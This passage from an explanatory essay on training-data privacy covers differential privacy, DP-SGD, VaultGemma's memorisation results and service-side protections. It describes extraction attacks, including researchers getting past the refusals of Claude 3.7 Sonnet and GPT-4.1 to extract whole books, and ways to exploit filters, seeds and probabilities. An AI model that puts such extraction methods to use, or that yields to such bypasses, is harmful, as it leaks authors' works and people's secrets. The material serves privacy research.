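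4. The attacker is also a user. In encryption, the recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, but here both roles belong to the same person.
5. There is then some piece of outside information that is useless by itself but reveals the sensitive fact when combined with the database's answers.

Dwork's example treats a person's exact height as sensitive. Suppose a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and an attacker has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker learns little about her height from the rumour alone, but can work it out exactly with the database, even if her height was never in the data.

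*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives a fuller proof that applies to almost any useful database. The proof turns the useful answers into a one-time pad, a random key that hides a message of the same length.

For example, suppose a company's database reveals that the building had 5,820 visitors last year, a number nobody could have guessed. Someone who knows the whole database adds 5820 to the door code, 7391, digit by digit without carrying, and gives the attacker the result, 2111. On its own, 2111 is consistent with every possible code. But the attacker can ask the database for the number of visitors, subtract it from 2111 in the same way, and get 7391.

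Real answers are not perfectly random, so Dwork and Naor use a standard tool that extracts a shorter, nearly random string from unpredictable data. If the database adds noise to its answers, an error-correcting code lets the attacker recover the same string from the slightly different answers. To prevent this, the noise would have to be heavy enough to make the answers useless.

This attack doesn't work against encryption. A helper who knows the message can't predict the ciphertext, because the sender uses fresh randomness, so the helper and the eavesdropper share no secret from which to build a pad. Ciphertext is supposed to be useless to an eavesdropper, whereas a database's answers are supposed to be useful. Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself".

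A language model seems to meet the same conditions. People ask it things they don't know, and honest users have no key that attackers lack. So we shouldn't expect any training method to give the training data semantic security and keep the model useful.

Dwork and Naor admit that their attacker is somewhat contrived, since it needs a hint from someone who already knows the secret. Someone who types "The code for the side door is" has no such hint, and the proof doesn't show that a useful model must complete the sentence correctly. The proof rules out the strongest privacy goal, but a developer can still try to stop the model from memorising the code.

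### What differential privacy promises instead

Terry Gross's height leaks even if she is left out of the database. Dwork therefore proposes differential privacy, which gives only a relative guarantee. A person may still be harmed because of the database, but the harm is almost as likely if they stay out of it.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *A Note on Differential Privacy*, express this in terms of what an attacker believes. They compare two attackers who see the same output, one of whom thinks it came from data in which one person's record was replaced by a blank. Whatever the two believed beforehand, the probabilities they then give to any event differ by at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.105 for ε = 0.1. The paper calls this property semantic privacy, after semantic security, which instead compares an attacker who sees the ciphertext with one who does not.

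For ε above about 0.7, this bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing, but larger values of ε can still protect long secrets. Balle and colleagues prove that if training is ε-differentially private, an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it blind. A random sixteen-digit card number has a blind chance of one in 10^16, so even at ε = 20 the attacker succeeds at most about once in 20 million attempts. At the same ε, the bound gives no protection to a four-digit code. In their experiments with handwritten digits, too, even a large ε stopped the reconstruction attack with almost no loss of accuracy.

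A model trained with the negligible ε that cryptographers would want could learn nothing from its data. Suppose a developer trains on 12.7 billion records with an ε of 2^-100 for each. We can use the hybrid argument, which also shows that encryption stays safe over many messages, to blank out the records one at a time and bound the total change in the model's behaviour at about 2^-66. The finished model would be practically indistinguishable from one trained on blank records.

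### Adding noise during training

The standard way to train a model with differential privacy is called DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, works out how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors on them, and makes a small change in that direction. DP-SGD limits how far any one example can push the weights, then hides the push with noise. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, set out each round of the algorithm, which goes roughly like this:

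1. Put each example in the batch with a small fixed probability, independently of the others.
2. For each example in the batch, compute its gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the error on that example.
3. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the gradients and divide by the intended batch size.
5. Add random noise to every number in the result, in proportion to C.
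6. Update the weights.

A door code is hard to predict, so in ordinary training it could produce a large gradient that pushes the model strongly towards memorising it. Step 3 limits the size of that gradient, and step 5 adds noise that obscures what remains. The model still learns grammar and common facts better than the code, because thousands of examples push it in the same direction while noise is added only once per batch.

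Like the random values in the Goldwasser–Micali scheme, the noise must be fresh and secret. The developer has to draw new noise each round and keep it secret, because anyone who knew it could subtract it. Unlike the randomness in encryption, the noise can't be removed with a key, so it stays in the developer's own results too.

In return, the guarantee covers the weights themselves, so it holds at any temperature and even for an attacker who reads every probability.

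### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with about one billion weights trained entirely with DP-SGD. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open model trained this way from the start. The developers split 13 trillion tokens of training data into sequences of 1,024 tokens. The average batch held about 518,000 sequences, and the noise for each weight was 0.61 times as large as the longest gradient a single sequence could contribute. The guarantee for each sequence is an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^-10.

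An attacker who thinks it equally likely that a sequence was or wasn't in the data can therefore be right at most about 88 percent of the time. In cryptography, that would count as a complete failure. It does much more to protect the content of a secret, as long as few sequences contain it. If k sequences do, ε rises to 2k, and δ grows more than sevenfold with each extra sequence. The table shows the highest chance the guarantee allows of the model producing a secret in one attempt. The second secret is a random string of 20 hexadecimal digits, which has about 10^24 possible values:

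| Sequences containing the secret | Four-digit code | 20 random hexadecimal digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | practically zero |
| 1 | 0.07% | 1 in 9 billion |
| 3 | 4% | 1 in 140 million |
| 5 | no limit | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 10 | no limit | 0.8% |
| 13 | no limit | no limit |

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain this informally in the blog post announcing VaultGemma. If a fact appears in only one sequence, the model essentially hasn't learned it, but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally provide it. The developers also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. A door code in one of those documents could have much less protection than the headline ε suggests.

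The developers tested for memorisation by running the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million passages from the training data. They found no exact copies, and no near copies with up to 10 percent of the tokens changed. All the earlier Gemma models, which Google trained without differential privacy, showed some memorisation on this test.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that the test was too easy, because a randomly chosen passage probably occurs only once, and models rarely memorise such text. They used 14,460 passages from the Pile, a public text collection, choosing ones that they say occur there at least five times. These are the shares that each model completed exactly:

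| Model | One attempt | Best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On this test, DP-SGD reduced exact copying by only about 30 percent. Some of that gap may be due to model size rather than privacy, because Gemma 2 2B is the larger model and larger models memorise more. The figure of five copies is doubtful, because the passages seem to come from the benchmark Al Sahili and colleagues used, whose passages reportedly occur only once in the Pile. Google's training data is much larger than the Pile, and outsiders can't check how often a passage occurs in it.

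We can use the guarantee to estimate how many training sequences contained a memorised string. In one case, Diwan and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 hexadecimal digits, and it produced the second half. The first half gives no clue to the second, so this is hard to explain as a lucky guess. According to the table, the model would be very unlikely to do this if only five sequences contained the hash, so Google's data probably contained it in about ten or more. That is consistent with the guarantee, which gives little protection to someone whose phone number appears on ten web pages.

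Diwan and colleagues also sent 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers contained details they could match to real people. They point out that this isn't evidence of memorisation, since they couldn't check the training data.

### The cost in quality

VaultGemma does much worse than Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size that Google trained without differential privacy. The technical report also compares it with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. These are some of the scores, in percent:

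| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers describe its quality as roughly that of ordinary models from five years earlier. Private training accounts for only some of the gap, since VaultGemma also uses the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. The drop is largest in trivia, which makes sense because the training algorithm treats an obscure fact that occurs in only a few sequences much like a secret.

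*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measures the effect on longer answers by scoring the share of statements that are factually supported. VaultGemma scored 43.2 percent on AI topics and 39.5 percent on science, while Gemma 3 1B scored 51.9 and 50.4 percent. The noise that hides private facts also seems to make the model get more public facts wrong.

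Developers can reduce the loss in model quality by using larger batches, which dilute the noise. Sinha and McKenna advise training a much smaller model on much larger batches than one would without privacy. They expect better methods to further narrow the gap between models trained with and without privacy.

Much less noise than VaultGemma's level of 0.61 may be enough to stop most copying. When Ganesh and colleagues trained models with the Gemma 2 design using small amounts of noise, memorisation fell substantially while error on new text hardly changed. At noise levels of 0.01 or more, most of the remaining "memorised" passages were predictable ones, such as "12345" followed by "6789". But the researchers tested only greedy decoding, which misses secrets whose tokens the model ranks second, and with so little noise the formal guarantee would be very weak.

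### Protecting only the known secrets

DP-SGD protects every word of every sequence equally, although most words aren't secret. A developer who can identify the secrets can focus the protection on them.

*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) protects the content of a secret but not its existence. In its example, "My SSN is 123-45-6789", only the number needs hiding. The paper calls a secret confidential if the trained model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained on the same data with the secret replaced by a blank placeholder. "Nearly indistinguishable" means the same ε and δ limits as in differential privacy.

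If software could find every secret, blanking them all out would meet this definition perfectly, with ε = 0 and no noise. Real detectors miss some, so confidentially redacted training combines redaction with DP-SGD. The software first removes repeated sentences and blanks out the secrets it finds. It then sets aside every sentence with a blank in it, along with any that a second, more cautious detector flags. The developer uses DP-SGD for the sentences set aside and ordinary training for the rest.

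If the first detector misses a fraction γ of secrets, and the second catches the rest, the ε for a randomly chosen secret falls to

ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1))

With an ε of 1 for DP-SGD and a detector that misses one secret in ten, this gives an ε of 0.16. But that figure is an average over the secrets the detector caught and those it missed. A person whose secret the detector missed still has an ε of 1.

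Zhao and colleagues tested the method by planting ten random six-digit numbers, 20 times each, in sets of customer-service dialogues and training small models on them. They report that the highest exposure among the ten was close to 0, out of a possible 19.9, while the models predicted new text almost as well as ones trained without protection. By chance, the highest of ten should be about 4, so this probably means only that the models had learned nothing noticeable about the numbers. When they blanked out secrets but added no noise, exposure rose sharply once the detector missed some.

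Removing repeated sentences probably provided much of the protection, because it cut 20 identical copies down to one. The same real secret often appears in several different sentences, which a filter for exact repeats would miss.

Ganesh and colleagues consider a trading company that trains a coding assistant on its own files. All employees may use the assistant, but only some are allowed to see the trading algorithms. The company owns the data and trains the model, so it can decide how much risk to accept for each secret. Employees are also allowed to know that a secret project exists, as long as they can't reconstruct it.

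Their definition therefore assigns each secret two probabilities: the attacker's chance of guessing it beforehand, and the highest chance the company will accept after the attacker has seen the model. In their experiment, the first was one in 10 billion and the second was between 0.02 and 0.1 percent. This lets the attacker's chance grow by a factor of millions. Semantic security would never permit that, but a company may accept a 0.1 percent chance of losing a secret.

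Short secrets again need more protection. The method turns the initial and final chances of guessing a secret into a limit on the average privacy loss. For a final chance of 0.1 percent, the limit is about 0.015 if the initial chance was one in 10 billion, but 0.0014 for a four-digit code.

A secret that appears in many files needs more noise, and DP-SGD adds the same noise for everyone, so one common secret can make the whole model worse. Ganesh and colleagues avoid this by using the files with the most common secrets less often, or not at all. They tested the method on a very small model and 1.7 million scientific abstracts, treating 100,000 uncommon words as the secrets. To imitate a larger company, they calculated the noise as if they had ten times as much data. The method needed about an eighth of the noise that DP-SGD needed on the full data, and the error on new text was about 7.5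 percent lower.

The method relies on someone listing the secrets and the files that contain them. Ganesh and colleagues say this may be the hardest part, and they didn't test ways of doing it because researchers can't publish datasets of real secrets. The comparison with encryption is weakest here, because a sender can encrypt a message without knowing which parts are sensitive, while this method can leave a secret unprotected if it isn't on the list.

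## What protects memorised text in deployed services?

Training with noise protects secrets in the weights but makes the model noticeably worse. Companies that sell access to the strongest models seem to rely mainly on other protections, most of them outside the model. Their services usually sample answers at random, and the company decides what users can request, change and see.

### Whole books from four services

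Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model only the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

The researchers scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that reappear in order in long, almost exact passages. Software finds runs of identical words, joins those separated by at most two words, and discards any passage shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100 words. Only identical words count, so retelling the plot in different words does not raise the score.

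These are some of the results, in percent of the book:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3 | 74.0 | 69.0 | 3.9 |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

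The paper's summary gives slightly higher figures for *Harry Potter*, including 95.8 percent for Claude. Across all the books, about three quarters of the runs extracted less than 10 percent. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of them could continue even its opening.

Extracting *Harry Potter* took few requests and, on three of the models, very little money:

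| Model | Requests | Cost | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words |

These counts leave out the attempts it took to defeat the safeguards, which numbered 258 for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1 on this book.

All the runs used a temperature of 0, and the researchers could not see token probabilities. The results therefore show how much memorised text a nearly fixed answer reveals, but little about how much sampling would have hidden. Each figure also comes from a single run, with other settings tuned separately for each model, so Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the models. GPT-4.1 scored low because it stopped complying after the first chapter, and a more intensive test extracted more from it.

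### How long a match has to be

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that commercial models, after further training on an author's books, could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of another book that was not in that training. Cooper (2026), one of the researchers behind the four-model study, disputes this figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

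The disputed figure includes any run of five words that matches the book, pooled across 100 answers to each prompt. The usual minimum for claiming memorisation is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches often happen by chance. The prompts also contained summaries of the passages, so a model could have taken some of the wording from there. In 24 of the 243 tests, the paper reported coverage of 20 to 51 percent although no answer matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row.

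Cooper thinks the paper is missing an experiment that runs the same test on books published after the models' training. In the paper's closest check, GPT-4o was trained on synthetic stories instead of real books and still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the paper treats as close to zero. Cooper accepts the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, as real extraction, and thinks it very plausible that further training could reveal a lot of undiscovered memorisation. Operators who let customers fine-tune a model should take that possibility seriously even if the 90 percent figure is wrong.

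The 100-word minimum in the study of four models easily passes Cooper's test. Cooper also distinguishes extracting text from replacing a book on the market, and points out that a scattered set of fragments costs far more than the book. This is less reassuring for secrets, because a thief can use a phone number on its own. A phone number is also much shorter than 37 words, so no match on one could meet the usual standard. A researcher would instead have to show that a model trained without the number rarely produces it.

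### What each protection changes

If p is the extraction probability, the chance that at least one of n answers contains the secret is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The common protections affect this formula in different ways:

| Protection | Effect on the formula | Works if the attacker has the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on requests | Caps n | No |
| Withheld token probabilities | Hides p without changing it | No |
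| Fixed temperature | Stops the attacker choosing the temperature that makes p largest | No |
| No user-set seed | Almost none | No |
| Filter for verbatim matches | Makes p zero for exact copies | No |
| Removing duplicates before training | Lowers p for repeated text | Yes |

When someone downloads a model and runs it themselves, the company cannot count their requests, hide the probabilities or filter the answers. Removing duplicates from the training data and training with DP-SGD, which adds noise, still help because they change what the weights contain.

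### Limits on requests

A limit works well only if p is much smaller than one divided by the number of answers allowed. The table gives the chance that an attacker sees the secret at least once:

| Answers allowed | p = 0.0625 (the door code) | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10% |

Limiting requests is awkward for the operator because extraction can take as few requests as ordinary work. The *Harry Potter* run on Claude produced about 160 words per request. A cap of 100 requests would have stopped it about a fifth of the way through the book, but would also have stopped many paying customers.

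Prices also limit extraction. Cooper and colleagues use a budget of 100,000 answers per passage, with which an attacker could extract 18.7 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* from Llama 3.1 70B if near copies count, or 12.3 percent if only exact copies do. In 2025, GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. At those prices, 100,000 answers of 50 tokens each to a 50-token prompt cost about $50. Trying this on every passage of a 100,000-token novel would cost about $100,000, so prices protect novels fairly well. They protect a single valuable secret much less, because an attacker might be willing to spend $50 on it.

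Prices also change. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering discounts of 30 percent on requests that can wait two hours and 40 percent on those that can wait eight. With the larger discount, the same money buys two thirds more answers.

### Withheld probabilities

Hiding the token probabilities takes away an attacker's easy ways of finding out which guesses are worth pursuing, but it doesn't make the model any less likely to output the secret.

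Using the token probabilities of Llama 2 7B, Cooper and colleagues showed that at least about one answer in 100 would be a near copy of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. This took about as much computation as generating 20 answers, and when they generated that many, none was a near copy. An attacker who sees only text would therefore need hundreds of answers to detect memorisation that an attacker with the probabilities could detect almost at once.

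For other purposes, attackers lose little when they can't see the model's probabilities. Membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data, worked only somewhat worse on GPT-4.1-mini with sampled text alone than with probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues extracted whole books without probabilities.

Operators also withhold probabilities more often than they restrict other settings. For example, a user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, tried each setting on the chat version of GPT-5 and found that it accepted temperature and top-p but not a request for probabilities.

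### Fixed temperature

Several newer models no longer let users choose the sampling settings. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 as the only permitted temperature. It allows a top-p of 0.99 or none, and no top-k. According to OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores all three settings. Users on the OpenAI forum reported that GPT-5 nano accepts only a temperature of 1.

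Fixing the temperature at 1 takes an option away from attackers, whatever the companies' reasons for doing it. In the altered door-code example, where the model ranks the right third digit second, an attacker who can choose T = 0.3 needs six answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing the code, while an attacker limited to T = 1 needs 59. But an attacker limited to T = 0 would never see the code, so a fixed temperature of 1 is not always the safer choice.

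Sampling does more to prevent exact copies of long texts. The longest passage from Gemini was about 12,000 tokens. If a model gave every right token a probability of 0.999, a sample at T = 1 would contain about twelve mistakes on average, and the chance of none would be about six in a million. But a reader might hardly notice a dozen changed words, and the scoring used by Ahmed and colleagues ignores gaps that small. The protection depends mainly on whether the model returns to the original after each mistake, which tests at temperature 0 can't show.

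### Seeds

A user-set seed makes a model's random draws repeatable. *Determinism & debugging*, a summary of OpenAI and Microsoft Azure documentation, says both companies describe this as "best effort" and don't guarantee identical answers.

Choosing the seed barely helps an attacker extract memorised text, because each seed gives one answer, so trying 100 seeds is much like asking 100 times without one. A known seed could instead help an attacker measure a token's probability. Sampling gives each token a segment of the range from 0 to 1, then picks the token whose segment contains a random number. An attacker who knew that number for each seed could find the edge of a token's segment to within 0.01 in about seven requests, by repeatedly halving the range. Measuring a probability near 0.25 that accurately by counting answers takes about 1,900 requests. Users don't normally know how a service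 turns a seed into a random number, so the risk is mostly theoretical, but encryption has to keep its random values secret for the same reason.

An operator could also compute the sampling seed from the prompt, much as Bellare and colleagues replaced the randomness in encryption with a hash of the message. Repeating a prompt would then give the same answer, but an attacker could easily get a new sample by changing the prompt.

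### Filters for verbatim text

A filter compares the model's output with the training data and blocks matches. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes two versions. One checks each finished answer and rejects it only if all of it appears in the training data, so an answer that copies a passage and then adds new text gets through. The other, called MemFree, checks short runs of words as the model writes them and changes only the copied parts. In the paper's tests, models could still leak training data with MemFree in place.

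Near copies are the main weakness of filters that block only exact text. Given the text before one *Gatsby* passage, Llama 1 13B continues with the exact words in about 14 percent of answers and with one of two particular near copies in about 21 percent. Such a filter would let both near copies through. Cooper and colleagues also found passages that the model can never write exactly but reproduces almost exactly more than 85 percent of the time, so the filter would never catch them.

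The Gemini service's filter against reciting copyrighted text cut off some early runs by Ahmed and colleagues, but their main run still produced about three quarters of *Harry Potter*.

Filters protect short secrets poorly. All 10,000 four-digit codes probably occur somewhere in a large training set, so a filter that blocked every match would stop the model from writing any four-digit number. Filters therefore have to ignore short strings such as 7391.

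For longer strings, an exact filter can even help someone confirm a guess. If a service blocks any sentence that appears in its training data, someone who suspects a particular sentence was there can ask the model to repeat it and see whether the service blocks the reply. This is close to encrypt-and-compare, because one blocked reply can be enough to confirm the guess. Sampling doesn't prevent this, because the filter's decision isn't random.

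### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated text much more readily than text they see once, so developers remove copies before training. *Merlin* (2026) summarises earlier research in which removing exact repeats reduced verbatim memorisation about tenfold. That figure measures how much text a model copies, and p for a particular secret may fall by much more or much less. Near copies also add to memorisation, each contributing about 0.8 times as much as an exact copy.

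*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) shows how well duplication in a dataset can predict memorisation. The researchers tried to predict which texts from a collection of chatbot conversations a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion weights would memorise. Given one memorised text and one that wasn't, they could identify the memorised one 96 percent of the time from the number of duplicates, and 79 percent of the time from the model's error on the texts. Duplicate counts are likely to predict memorisation this well only in datasets with many repeats, as this one had. The researchers removed duplicates before their main experiments to study the memorisation that duplication doesn't explain.

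Finding every copy is hard because the usual method looks for documents that are nearly the same overall. In the 2026 prediction study, two texts counted as near duplicates if they shared at least 80 percent of their distinct five-token runs. Suppose two 100-token emails have different messages but end with the same 54-token signature, including a phone number. Each email has 96 such runs, and the two share 50 of the 142 distinct runs between them, or 35 percent. The filter keeps both emails, so the phone number appears twice in the training data.

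*GneissWeb* (2025) reports this kind of leftover repetition in FineWeb, a large web collection that had already gone through near-duplicate removal. The GneissWeb team therefore also deleted repeated passages within documents. To make this feasible, they split the data into parts and cleaned each separately, so two copies in different parts could both survive. The problem is harder for companies that keep adding data, because near-duplicate removal is difficult to scale to large, changing collections (*FOLD*, 2026).

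Cleaning training data can also leak information about it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that when a filter removes one text because another is present, an attacker can sometimes work out with high confidence whether a particular text was in the training set.

Removing every duplicate from the training data still leaves one copy of each secret. Al Sahili and colleagues' experiment with phone numbers showed that a model can memorise a secret from one copy if training goes over it several times.
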